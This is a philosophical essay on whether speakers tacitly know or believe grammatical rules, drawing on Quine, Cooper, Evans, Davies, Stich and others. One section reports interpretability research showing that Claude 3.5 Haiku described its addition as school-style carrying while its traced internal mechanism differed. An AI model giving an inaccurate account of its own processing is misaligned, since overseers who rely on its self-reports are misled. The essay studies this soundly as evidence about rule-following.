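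A linguist who found a complete grammar of English would know that others fitted equally well, because any grammar stated as a set of axioms can be restated with different ones. Samet reports that Stich called this "an embarrassment of riches". We cannot avoid choosing among the equivalent grammars by saying that speakers believe all of them, because a person can believe something under one description but not under another. In Samet's example, Ralph may know that Ortcutt is the man with the umbrella without knowing that he is the head of the Scottish Secret Service, even if both descriptions fit Ortcutt and nobody else. Similarly, a speaker could believe one version of the tag rule without believing the other.

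### The Danish schoolboys

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1972) imagined two schools in Denmark where boys learn English. One school uses an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars are extensionally equivalent, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Quine said that both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, because both describe it truly, but that each guides only the boys who learned it, because guiding is "a matter of cause and effect". Both grammars also fit the speech of people who grew up speaking English, but Quine thought that neither guides them, apart from some bits of grammar they learned at school.

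Quine added that a rule guides someone's behaviour only if he knows the rule and can state it. Samet notes that this is not obviously the same as the rule causing the behaviour. A boy might still be able to recite Jespersen's rules years after they stopped affecting how he talks. A rule might also cause the behaviour of someone who cannot state it, as Chomsky claims about native speakers. So the boys' ability to say which grammar they learned is good evidence of what guides them only if they still use that grammar.

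### No entity without identity

Cooper based an argument against tacit knowledge on another of Quine's ideas, "no entity without identity", which means that we should not suppose there are things of a certain kind unless we can say what makes one of them the same as, or different from, another. Suppose a functionalist, who identifies mental states by their causes and effects, says that a speaker believes the first version of the tag rule. Cooper argues that the speaker's behaviour gives us no reason to attribute this belief rather than belief in the second version, because she would say exactly the same things in either case. She could settle the matter by avowing one of the rules, or by acknowledging it when somebody stated it, but ordinary speakers do neither. Cooper concludes that we should not attribute either belief, since nothing distinguishes them.

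This makes recognition more important than it was in Cooper's comparison with the chess players, because he can now say that, without recognition, there is no fact about which rule she believes.

Samet compares the linguist to a coroner who has equally good evidence against two suspects. The coroner may have to let both go, but the verdict should still be murder, because a man with a bullet in his heart did not die of natural causes. Similarly, we might be sure that some grammar in the speaker's mind explains her speech without being able to tell which. Cooper replies that the coroner could have had more evidence, such as a witness who saw the shot. He thinks no further evidence could decide between the rival rules of grammar, since they are equivalent by definition, and his argument depends on this claim.

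### What else could separate the hypotheses?

Samet replies that hypotheses about which grammar a speaker uses are not equivalent even though the grammars are. The hypothesis that a boy uses Jespersen's grammar is a claim about the boy, and facts other than the sentences he produces can count for or against it. Even if he has forgotten his English lessons, we can find out which school he went to and which textbook his class used.

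Native speakers did not attend such a school, so Samet needs another kind of evidence for them. One example is an experiment that Thomas Bever and two colleagues published in 1969. They played a sentence into one of a listener's ears and a click into the other, then asked where in the sentence the click had occurred. Listeners tended to place it nearer to a phrase boundary than it really was. If one grammar puts a phrase boundary at that point and an equivalent grammar does not, this result favours the first. The listeners had to report when they heard the click, but they did not have to describe any rules of grammar or know what a phrase is.

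The experiment cannot distinguish between grammars that divide sentences into the same phrases, as the two versions of the tag rule might. Samet also imagines an extreme case in which we examine people's brains after they die. A thousand students learned English from Jespersen's grammar and another thousand from the Latin one, and we find a brain feature that is the same within each group but differs between the groups. If a native speaker's brain matched those of Jespersen's students in this feature, that would be some evidence that she had been using Jespersen's rules, even though she could never have said so. Samet admits that this is far-fetched. People probably don't acquire a first language the way they learn a second one from a textbook, and the students in one group might share the feature because they all took the same drug. But even a far-fetched example is enough to answer Cooper's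 claim that no evidence was possible.

Cooper might object that this sort of evidence is never conclusive, because someone could always invent another hypothesis to fit it. Samet answers that the same is true of avowals. He imagines that we see our neighbour Cohen running to the station. Cohen may think he is late, or he may think he is on time but the train will leave early. That evening he tells us that his watch was wrong and he thought he was late. We would normally believe him, but a compulsive liar might say this even if he had expected the train to leave early. The second hypothesis therefore still fits everything Cohen did and said, provided we add that he lies. A standard that lets us attribute a belief only when no rival hypothesis could fit the evidence would stop us from attributing one to Cohen too. If we need only a good reason to prefer one hypothesis, an avowal can provide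 one, but so can clicks or a school record.

This is a good answer to Cooper's argument. Linguists still have a great deal of work to do, because we can know that evidence is possible without knowing which version of the tag rule English speakers use, or whether they use either.

Quine seems to have later accepted that such evidence is possible. In a reply to Harman, which Samet quotes, he suggested that we could discover a child's "implicit system of grammatical rules" from the order in which she masters constructions. He also thought that clicks were an ingenious way to study a speaker's tacit rules. He still denied that such findings would reveal the one correct grammar of English, because he held that any grammar that yields the right sentences is correct, and that linguists may choose one for translating and another for describing what goes on in speakers. But that disagreement is about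 what to call the grammar of a language, and it doesn't support Cooper.

### Can a simulation identify the rule?

Before Cooper, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1968) proposed a way to identify tacit knowledge without asking the person. He argued that the nervous system contains and uses information about how to do things like tie shoes, even though we cannot say what the steps are. He illustrated this with an imaginary little man in the head who keeps a library of instruction manuals. When you want to tie your shoes, the man takes down the volume on shoe-tying and presses a button for each step.

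Fodor suggested that we can find out what a person tacitly knows by considering the best possible simulation of that person. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth knows how to snap her fingers but cannot explain how she does it. We build a robot that snaps its fingers as she does by running through a series of instructions. If the robot is an optimal simulation of Ruth, Fodor says, then she tacitly knows those instructions. He defends this inference from robots to people by a general principle of scientific reasoning, that like effects probably have like causes.

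Quine's schoolboys show how inferring like causes from like effects can go wrong. We could program one robot with Jespersen's grammar and another with the Latin one, and both would talk exactly like all the boys. By that inference, we would conclude from the first robot that every boy uses Jespersen's grammar, and from the second that every boy uses the Latin one.

Fodor can reply that an optimal simulation needs more than the right output. He required it to use only elementary operations, which the person's nervous system can perform but cannot break down further. It must also meet the usual standards for scientific theories, such as simplicity and agreement with neighbouring sciences. These conditions would exclude many programs. For instance, we could not explain the sphere-sorting machine by supposing that it calculates densities if it contains nothing that can divide. But the conditions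 would not settle which of Quine's two grammars each boy uses. Half the boys use each grammar, so a human nervous system can use either. If Jespersen's grammar is simpler, the simplicity condition would lead us to attribute it to all the boys, and we would be wrong about half of them.

A better reply is to require the simulation to match more than the sentences people produce. We could also require it to take longer over the sentences that people take longer over, make the same mistakes, and learn constructions in the same order. Fewer programs would pass this test. But we would then need facts about the person to choose the simulation, so we could not use the simulation to avoid looking for such facts. Fodor's own example of depth perception works this way. The texture of a surface, such as a pebble beach, looks finer the further away it is, and Fodor cites psychological evidence that people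 judge distance by how quickly the texture changes. That evidence entitles us to say that the nervous system keeps track of texture. We could not learn how people judge distance from a robot that did it equally well by sending out sound waves.

### A language with a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans (1981) described more exactly what it would take for one of two equivalent theories to be true of a speaker. He invented a tiny language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are a hundred sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy. So "Fa" means that John is bald.

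We can state what all the sentences mean in either of two ways. The first theory has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence:

- "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.
- "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy, and so on.

The second theory has an axiom for each of the twenty words and a rule for combining them:

- "a" stands for John, "b" stands for Harry, and so on for the other names.
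- "F" applies to whoever is bald, "G" applies to whoever is happy, and so on for the other predicates.
- A sentence made of a predicate and a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to the person the name stands for.

The second theory does not list the meaning of "Fa", but we can derive it. "Fa" is true if and only if "F" applies to the person "a" stands for. "a" stands for John, and "F" applies to him if and only if he is bald, so "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The same reasoning gives the right meaning for the other ninety-nine sentences, so the two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence. Two people who understood the whole language would use it in the same way, even if the first theory were true of one of them and the second of the other.

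Evans proposed that each axiom should correspond to a disposition of the speaker. According to the second theory, she has a disposition connected with "a", which shows itself whenever she hears a sentence about John. Evans took a disposition to be the state responsible for what she does, and not only a fact about what she will do. Facts of that kind can't distinguish the two theories, because anyone who understands all hundred sentences will understand the ten that contain "a", however she manages it. If the second theory is true of her, one state helps her to understand all ten, whereas if the first is true, she understands each because of a different state.

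Wright (1986) contrasts this proposal with the view that speakers implicitly believe the axioms. On Evans's view, the axioms describe dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, which leaves open whether the states behind those dispositions are beliefs.

We can find out which states a speaker has by watching her learn the language or lose it. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, and a learner hears nineteen sentences: "a" with every predicate, and "F" with each of the other nine names. If she has learned what the words mean and how to combine them, she will understand the other eighty-one sentences the first time she hears them. If she has only memorised sentences, she will understand just the nineteen. Now suppose she later has a stroke and can no longer understand "Fa". If she had a single state for the name "a", and the stroke destroyed it, she will have lost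 the other nine sentences containing "a" at the same moment. If she had a separate state for each sentence, there is no reason to expect that losing one would affect the rest.

Such evidence needs careful interpretation, because a patient who could no longer hear the sound of "a" would also fail to understand all ten sentences, though she might still know whom the name stands for. We could check for this by asking her to repeat the word or by showing it to her in writing. This is an ordinary problem of experimental design, and solving it doesn't require asking the patient what rules she follows.

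A third theory is harder to distinguish from the second. It has no separate rule of combination, because the axiom for each predicate already covers how it combines with names. For example, under one axiom, "F" together with any name makes a sentence that is true if and only if the person named is bald. This theory also has one axiom for each word, so it makes the same predictions as the second about learning and losing words. The philosopher Martin Davies suggested looking at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose people started to use all these sentences to say how somebody was yesterday. A speaker with one state for combining words could adjust all at once, while a speaker whose ten predicates each had their own way of combining with names might have to adjust ten times.

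Davies generalized Evans's idea into a requirement that the causal structure of the speaker's ability mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. If the theory uses a single axiom to derive the meanings of ten sentences, a single causal factor in the speaker must help explain her understanding of all ten. Two theories can assign the same meaning to every sentence but derive those meanings differently, in which case at most one of them correctly describes how a given speaker understands the language.

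This supplies the identity conditions that Cooper asked for without mentioning avowal or acknowledgement. If two statements of the tag rule did not differ in how the rule worked in the speaker, it would be hard to see why we should count them as different rules. This is a reply to Cooper's possible objection that many theories could share the same structure and differ only in wording. The more serious difficulty is practical, because we usually cannot observe which states in a person's brain help her to understand which sentences. We have to rely on indirect evidence from learning, illness and experiments with clicks.

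### How a language model adds

Researchers can look for the causal structure of an artificial neural network directly by recording every activation while it runs, changing some of them, and seeing what happens to the output. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in his sense. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that large language models can, because they can satisfy his conditions. One of these is causal systematicity, which requires that a common causal process underlie the cases that a rule treats alike.

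The clearest example of such an investigation concerns addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Individual neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because each tends to play many unrelated roles. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, therefore trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activations. In place of neurons it has 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as the state of Texas or a number that ends in 6. For each prompt, they then drew a graph showing which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

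The graph describes the replacement model, so it gives only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed the original model's activations. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph suggested that it does so through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

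A trace of how the model adds 36 and 59 showed two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 95. Children learn this method at school, but the graph showed a different one. The researchers also traced the answer "95" in the conversation that included this question and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method there. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned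 to do addition through a separate process, as training adjusted its weights to make its answers more accurate.

The case resembles Quine's story about the schoolboys. The school method and the two paths both give 95, and for most purposes we could not tell from a model's answers which it used. The model's self-report supports the school method, but the evidence from inside the network supports the two paths. Fodor's proposal would probably have misled us too, because a programmer simulating something that adds would naturally choose carrying, which is simple and uses only elementary steps.

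The feature for last digits also plays the role that Evans expected of a word axiom, since a single state contributes to many answers and altering it changes an answer in the way we would expect. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see when each feature was active. A feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9, in either order, is relevant to 200 of those sums. They found the same feature active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the right year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for a 6 and a 9 with one for two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead. Evans had to rely on strokes for evidence of this sort, but the researchers could produce it by altering the model.

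### How far can we trust the tracing?

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to publish successful cases, and even these capture only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. They also simplified the graphs by removing the weaker connections and grouping similar features by hand, so their own expectations could have influenced the result.

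These limits matter more for what the graph leaves out than for what it contains. The experiment with *Polymer* is strong evidence that the feature for last digits helps produce answers, but there is no comparable experiment showing that the model never carries a 1. Perhaps some part of it does and the replacement model missed it. The model's explanation is also partly right, because the graph contains a step that combines 6 and 9. The safest conclusion is that the model's description leaves out the rough estimate, which is an important part of how it adds, and mentions carrying a 1, for which the researchers found no evidence.

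The model's reply may also have been meant to justify its answer rather than to describe its own processing. A teacher who asks a child how she got 95 often wants only a correct method. Read that way, the reply is a good justification, but it is even less help to Cooper, who needed a statement that tells us which rule the system follows.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in language models differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. They present evidence that this representation plays a causal role in addition, and propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm. Adding on a clock means turning the hand, so five hours after nine o'clock it points to two. This may be a different procedure from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since different models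 could learn to add in different ways, or it may be a more detailed account of something similar. If one full turn of the helix stood for ten, a point's direction from the center would give the last digit of a number, and its height would give the number's rough size. Researchers would have to apply both methods of analysis to the same model to decide between these possibilities.

It would also help to test the tracing method on a mechanism that researchers already understand, so that they can compare the graph with the right answer. A follow-up study, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, does this. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, went further with a much simpler system, a model they trained to add whole numbers. They claim to have completely verified both the procedure it follows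 and how the network carries it out, including rare cases that could cause mistakes. The network can only add, so it cannot avow or acknowledge a rule. If Quirke and colleagues are right, we still know which rule it follows better than we know which rule any English speaker follows.

Cooper was right to ask what would make it true that a system follows one rule rather than an equivalent one, but wrong to think that we could find out only from avowal or acknowledgement. In the addition case, someone who relied on the self-report alone would probably have picked the wrong procedure. The evidence about people is much weaker, and we may never learn which version of the tag rule, if either, a speaker follows when she says "didn't he?" That would justify suspending judgement between the two versions, but not denying that she follows one of them.

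## Is unreportable information a belief or something less?

Suppose linguists found a single state in a speaker's brain that helps to produce "won't he?", "didn't she?" and every other tag. This is the kind of causal evidence Evans asked for, and suppose it established that one version of the tag rule guides her. She still might not believe the rule. As Cooper's point about the narrowing pupil showed, a nervous system can register a fact and respond to it without the person believing anything. We need to know what separates beliefs from other states that carry information, and whether being able to report a state is part of the difference.

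Stich (1978) returned to the problem in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, seven years after denying that speakers need to know any grammar. He called a state "subdoxastic" if it helps to cause a belief but is not a belief. For example, a person with no training in linguistics can learn from a few samples to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical. She believes her verdict on a new sentence but cannot say how she reached it. Stich assumed for the sake of argument that states storing the rules of her grammar help to cause the verdict, though he suspected that the mind does not store rules in this form.

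He took another example from Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to float in front of or behind the rest. The only clue to depth was binocular disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes. People could report the depth but not the disparity.

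Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of the same person, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but generally could not point to any difference between the two. Stich thinks it intuitively clear that the rule, the disparity and the pupil size are not things these people believe, and he asks what makes it clear.

### Two marks of belief

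Stich argues that beliefs have two features that these states lack. One is access to consciousness. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say it is so when asked, and can generally also tell us whether she believes it. Stich distinguishes these abilities because toddlers often have only the first. A toddler may agree that the dog is outside but have no answer to "Do you believe that?" So the simplest form of access involves a statement about the world, not a self-report. Even a paralysed person can have this access, because she will still be aware of the answer when she hears the question.

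Stich adds the condition that nothing is blocking the normal route from belief to awareness. He has some doubts about psychoanalysis, but he would consider calling an apparently subdoxastic state a belief if there were evidence that some mechanism was actively keeping it out of consciousness. He is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are "by nature not open to conscious awareness or reporting". This clarifies Nagel's phrase "in principle": a state can count as reportable in principle if removing an obstruction would make it reportable, but not if that would require creating a new route to awareness. Stich argues that our ordinary concept of belief requires this distinction, which will not persuade someone who thinks that psychology should revise the concept.

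The other mark is inferential integration. Someone who believes that Paris is in France can use this to work out that she will need euros there, or that a quiz show contestant has lost. Given the right other beliefs, almost any belief can lead to almost any other, so Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous". Suppose that your language system stores a rule, *r*, and that you come to believe that if *r* is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although a linguist who accepted the same conditional and explicitly believed *r* probably would, even if *r* were false.

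Information also does not easily enter a subdoxastic state. You could come to believe that a dot is displaced on your left retina because an expert told you so or you read it off an instrument. But you probably could not infer your way from any belief into the state that represents the displacement in your visual system. That state in turn leads only to beliefs about how things look, mainly how far away they seem.

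Hess's experiment helps to show which mark matters more, because some of his subjects could presumably have noticed the pupils if asked, so it is not obvious that they lacked access. Stich still thinks they had no belief about the pupils. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name recalls a belief she already had, but a question about the pupils would have led the men to form a new one. Stich thinks this because the men's earlier state was isolated. A man who noticed that the earlobes were also larger in the retouched photograph would not have concluded that several features had been enlarged.

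Harman rejected the distinction. The visual system seems to infer how far away things are from cues such as texture and overlap. Harman held that inference relates beliefs to beliefs, and concluded that even the stimulation of the retina is a belief. Stich agreed that perception may involve inference, but took this to show that states other than beliefs can take part in inference. The dispute is about more than a word, because if we called all these states beliefs, as Harman did, the ones that combine freely with each other would still differ from the rest, and we would need a new name for them.

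### The poisoned soup

Evans stated a similar requirement in terms of action. A belief, he held, must be "at the service of many distinct projects", and other beliefs must mediate its influence on each of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She may refuse to eat it, warn her friends, or serve it to her enemies. If she wants to become immune to cyanide and thinks that small daily doses will work, she may even eat a spoonful a day. A rat conditioned to avoid the same soup has a state that explains only this avoidance, so by Evans's requirement that state is not a belief.

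Susie could do all four things without mentioning the soup, and her behaviour would still be good evidence of her belief. So the rat's inability to talk is not what keeps it from counting as a believer. If a rat kept its young away from the soup and pushed the bowl towards a rival, it would start to look like a believer too.

The tag rule only helps a speaker produce or interpret sentences, whether she is using them to flatter, to threaten or to ask the way to the station. Grammar may therefore serve more projects than any belief about soup, but it makes the same contribution to each. Susie's belief makes her avoid the soup or eat it depending on what else she believes and wants, while the speaker's wants don't change how the rule applies to "won't he?" This is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, if Evans is right, a speaker's relation to the grammar is not a full-fledged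 belief and perhaps not a belief at all.

### When the marks come apart

Reportability and integration usually occur together, so to find out which one makes a state a belief, we have to look at unusual cases where only one is present.

| | Integrated | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| **Reportable** | Susie's belief that the soup contains cyanide | A delusion that a patient asserts but hardly reasons from |
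| **Not reportable** | The belief of the patient with the girdle, before therapy, that people think less of him for being fat | The tag rule; the disparity between a viewer's retinal images |

Declan Smithies thinks that whether information counts as a belief depends on access. In The Brains Blog's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, which summarises part of his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), he argues that to believe something is to be disposed to judge consciously that it is so. He starts from the fact that we hold beliefs, but not subdoxastic states, to standards of rationality. For example, a linguist may sincerely reject a rule that her own language system uses, and nobody would accuse her of contradicting herself.

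Smithies then adapts Stich's example to each of the mixed cases. In the first, you are disposed to judge that *r* is true, and you believe that if *r* is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but you are not disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. Smithies says this would be irrational. It would not be irrational if *r* were merely stored in your language system, so you must believe *r*, even though the state is isolated.

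His book also gives a real example, which Malmgren repeats in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*. People with Capgras delusion think that an impostor has replaced their spouse. They say so, but the delusion tends to stay isolated from their other beliefs. We would expect someone who believed this to look for the missing spouse, for instance, but a patient with an isolated delusion might not.

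Malmgren replies that the delusion probably results from an impairment that interferes with inferences the state would otherwise support. A state can be integrated even when something interferes with its inferences, just as, for Stich, a belief can be accessible even when repression blocks it. If *r* were isolated because of how human minds are built, the charge of irrationality would be much less convincing. Malmgren finds it implausible that rationality requires inferences we could make only by substantially reconfiguring our minds.

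This seems right, and the imagined case has a further problem. Someone who affirms *r* whenever we ask, but can do nothing else with it, resembles the Danish boy who can still recite Jespersen's rules after they have stopped affecting how he talks. Even the boy can probably draw some conclusions from the rules. Smithies would say that his subject judges *r* to be true rather than merely reciting it, but it is hard to see what would show this if she never drew any conclusion from *r*.

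Now suppose that *r* combines with your belief about what follows from it and leads you to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but you are not disposed to judge that *r* is true. Smithies finds this irrational as well, because you accept a conclusion without being disposed to accept the premise it depends on. He infers that the hidden state does not rationally commit you to the conclusion and so is not a belief. But if you believe *r*, you have reasoned correctly from two of your beliefs, and your only failing is that you cannot identify one of them. The example therefore gives no independent reason to deny that you believe *r*, although Smithies also has a wider theory that ties belief to consciousness.

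One inference about Chomsky would be weak evidence of a belief in any case. Suppose a speaker also rejects other claims that conflict with *r*, bets money on predictions that follow from it, and stops doing both after hearing a series of sentences that *r* cannot explain. Each time, she says she is going on a hunch. Her hidden state does most of what an ordinary belief in *r* would do, and it would be odd to deny that it is a belief just because she cannot say where her hunches come from.

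The patient with the girdle is a more realistic example, because his belief affects what he wears, whom he befriends and what he says about his weight. But if only repression keeps him from reporting it, Stich could accept it as a belief too, so the example does not show that a belief can be inaccessible by nature.

Malmgren thinks that some states are inaccessible by nature yet significantly integrated, but she does not count them as beliefs. On her view, a belief must be open to self-reflection, and we must be able to revise it directly by deliberating. We could change the mind of the speaker with the hunches by exposing her to more sentences, but not by discussing *r* with her. This is a real difference from ordinary belief, though it seems smaller than the difference between Susie's belief and a statement that its owner can only repeat. If we have to choose one mark of belief, integration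 is a better choice than accessibility. But this does not help the defender of tacit grammar much, because the tag rule, as far as we know, is neither integrated nor accessible.

### Knowledge by tacit deduction

The linguist's best reply is that the rule does take part in inference, as Graves, Katz and four co-authors argued in "Tacit Knowledge" (1973). Samet explains that on their model we attribute tacit knowledge only to account for some explicit knowledge. We would not credit a cyclist with knowing mechanics simply because she stays upright. But a speaker knows explicitly that "John will go, doesn't he?" is wrong, and we can reasonably ask how she knows.

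Johnston, in *What Might Speakers "Tacitly Know"?*, spells out what the argument requires. Let *p* be the fact about the sentence and *r* the rule. The speaker tacitly deduces *p* from *r* if:

- *p* follows validly from *r*;
- *p* is not directly evident;
- she is not aware of *r*; and
- nothing else she knows or believes could explain her awareness of *p*.

If a speaker knows *p* and *r* is true, then she tacitly knows *r*. Stich had already questioned the starting point in 1971, when he suggested that speakers judge only whether a string of words sounds like others they have been given, not its grammatical properties. Johnston thinks speakers judge whether sentences are acceptable, and allows that these judgements might require tacit knowledge of some rule. She objects to the last condition in the list because other rules would explain the same judgements, a familiar objection that evidence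 from learning and experiments may answer.

A more serious difficulty is that the speaker's beliefs seem to have little effect on the rule, even though the rule contributes to her beliefs about sentences. "John will go, won't he?" would probably sound just as good to her even if a teacher persuaded her that "isn't it?" is the only correct tag. The rule did respond to evidence when she was learning English as a child, but only to the speech she heard. She also can't use the tag rule to work out anything about Chomsky, whereas she can work out from Susie's warning that the soup is unsafe for the dog.

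Julesz's experiment fits the model nearly as well as grammar does. A viewer knows that a square of dots looks nearer than the rest. This follows from the disparity between her retinal images, together with some principles about depth. She is aware of neither the disparity nor the principles, and nothing else she believes explains what she knows about the square. If the model applies to her, she tacitly knows the positions of dots on her retinas. Defenders could accept this, but tacit knowledge would then include states that fall well short of belief. They could instead exclude such cases by requiring more than a one-way contribution, but that requirement might exclude the tag rule too.

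Barber (2003), in his *Introduction* to the collection *Epistemology of Language*, describes another way to defend the linguist. We might say that knowledge is accessible if it plays a role in a person's wider cognitive life, and that people's linguistic behaviour shows that their knowledge of grammar plays such a role. But this behaviour shows only that this knowledge helps them use and judge sentences, which Stich and Evans never denied.

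Chomsky responded by adopting the word "cognize" for a relation like knowledge, but without the features that cause the trouble. This avoids an argument about the meaning of "know", but Barber points out that stipulating a term does not provide an explanation. We understand how Susie's belief explains what she does because we know how beliefs combine with desires. A linguist who says that speakers cognize a rule has to explain in some other way how the rule affects what they say.

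### Rules made of unfamiliar concepts

Martin Davies listed three differences between tacit and ordinary knowledge. What a speaker tacitly knows is inaccessible to her consciousness, it is inferentially isolated from other things she knows, and it involves concepts that she possesses only tacitly. The difference in concepts is easier to see with a rule more technical than the one for tags. Barber gives this pair of sentences:

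- The fact that he has resigned won't change anything.
- The fact that he hasn't resigned will change anything.

English speakers accept the first sentence and reject the second, at least when nobody stresses "anything". Both contain a negative word before "anything", so word order alone does not explain the difference. Linguists explain it by a relation called c-command. One part of a sentence c-commands another if neither contains the other and the phrase immediately around the first also contains the second. "Anything" needs a word such as "won't" or "hasn't" that c-commands it. In the second sentence, "hasn't" is inside the clause about his resignation, so it does not c-command "anything". Speakers notice at once that something is wrong, but very few of them could think of the explanation in these terms.

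According to Skidelsky's *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (2007), Davies considered the need for concepts the most basic of the three differences. He counted information as accessible if being in the state enables a person to have thoughts with that content, whether or not she can report them, and she can have such thoughts only if she has the concepts. He thought that integration depends on concepts too. One reason he did not treat access as basic was Fodor's observation about ordinary reasoning. A person may infer that the match is off from the premises that it is raining and that rain means no match. She can give both premises as her reasons, yet be unable to state the general rule of inference she followed. That rule is unconscious, but it belongs with her beliefs rather than with the processing of retinal images.

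A defender of access could reply that the access criterion applies to states, and the rule of inference is a process. Davies saw that this reply raises a problem, because the rules of grammar are probably processes too. If they are, nothing in the speaker's mind represents the tag rule, and the question of whether she believes it hardly arises. Skidelsky answers that a process needs something to work on, so the states that represent a sentence's structure could still be subdoxastic because they are inaccessible. That would save access as a mark of belief, but a speaker still could not believe a rule that is only a process. Skidelsky also doubts that access, integration or concepts can give a principled boundary.

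Missing concepts may not be a separate obstacle to belief. As Barber notes, people disagree about what it is to lack a concept, and one possibility is that it is just the failure of the supposed knowledge to combine with the person's other thoughts. To find out whether a speaker had the concept of c-command without knowing the term, we might see whether she could spot the relation in a family tree, or wonder whether Japanese uses it. If she could, that would be evidence both that she had the concept and that the information was integrated with her other thoughts.

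Johnston rightly says that every speaker could acquire the explicit knowledge that linguists have now. But a speaker who took a syntax course would gain a new belief about c-command. The state that already made some sentences sound wrong to her would continue to do so, while the new belief would let her argue about syntactic theory.

### How isolated is too isolated?

Stich says that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated, but he does not say how isolated a state must be to fall short of belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that verbal states are less sophisticated than we might suppose, and non-verbal states more so. If both kinds of state meet Stich's criterion only imperfectly, both are candidates for belief. Suppose a woman moves her kitchen bin to the other side of the room. She can tell visitors where it is, but for weeks she keeps carrying rubbish to the old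 corner. Her statements and her movements seem to come from different states, and each is cut off from some of what she does. We cannot assume that the state behind her statements is the belief just because she can report it.

People can also keep ordinary beliefs apart. An accountant may explain compound interest to clients all day and never think about what it is doing to her own credit card debt, though she certainly believes what she tells them. This would be a problem if believing something required people to connect it with everything else they believe. But few people draw more than a small fraction of the conclusions open to them, and Stich requires only that a state could enter into such inferences. If a friend asks the accountant what she will owe in five years, she can work it out, whereas no such reminder would help a speaker to reason from the tag rule.

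This still does not give us a precise boundary, and there may not be one. Malmgren is attracted to the view that a belief is a cluster of dispositions, of which some are essential and enough of the others must be present. She finds it very implausible, for instance, that someone could believe something without any tendency to reconsider it in light of evidence, unless something interfered. On such a view, we could reasonably classify some states either way, and the woman's sense of where the bin is may be one of them. The tag rule is less borderline, because it has only one kind of use and is unaffected by nearly everything else the speaker knows.

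### Failure to report as a symptom

Stich ended his paper by asking why access and integration go together. He suspected that this was no accident but did not explain it. One possible explanation is that answering a question is a goal like any other. If Susie wants to tell a guest what is in the soup, a state that can serve her other goals can normally serve this one too. If so, an integrated state in someone who can speak will usually be reportable, and a speaker's inability to state or recognise the tag rule will be a symptom of the rule's isolation.

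If so, the rule's isolation counts against her believing it, and her failure to report it matters only as evidence of that isolation. If a surgeon connected the rule to her speech, so that she recited it whenever we asked, the rule would be no more like a belief than before. When paralysis, repression or the lack of a language explains why someone reports nothing, his silence is no evidence that the information is isolated. We would have to find out what else the information helps him do, as we did with the rat and the soup.

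## Does any theory of belief make self-report necessary?

If answering a question is only one of the things a belief helps us do, then someone could have a belief that helps with all the others but never produces an answer. A philosopher could reject this picture of belief, and if a better theory required self-report, Susie's information about the soup might guide her in many ways and still not be a belief until she could say she had it.

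### What do philosophers think a belief is?

Most philosophers of mind think that believing something typically means having a mental representation of it that one can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then doesn't think about snails for several days. Kai then remembers the fact while watching a video about molluscs with a child, and mentions it. On a representational theory, Kai had the belief all along, and it helped cause the remark.

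Jerry Fodor thought that these representations were sentences in a "language of thought" that all humans share but nobody speaks. Such a sentence is a belief if the person who has it can use it to reason and to work out how to get what she wants. Other representationalists think that beliefs are more like maps. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis. Someone whose mind stored information this way would have many beliefs that she had never put into words. On either view, reporting a belief is only one of the ways a person can use a representation she already has.

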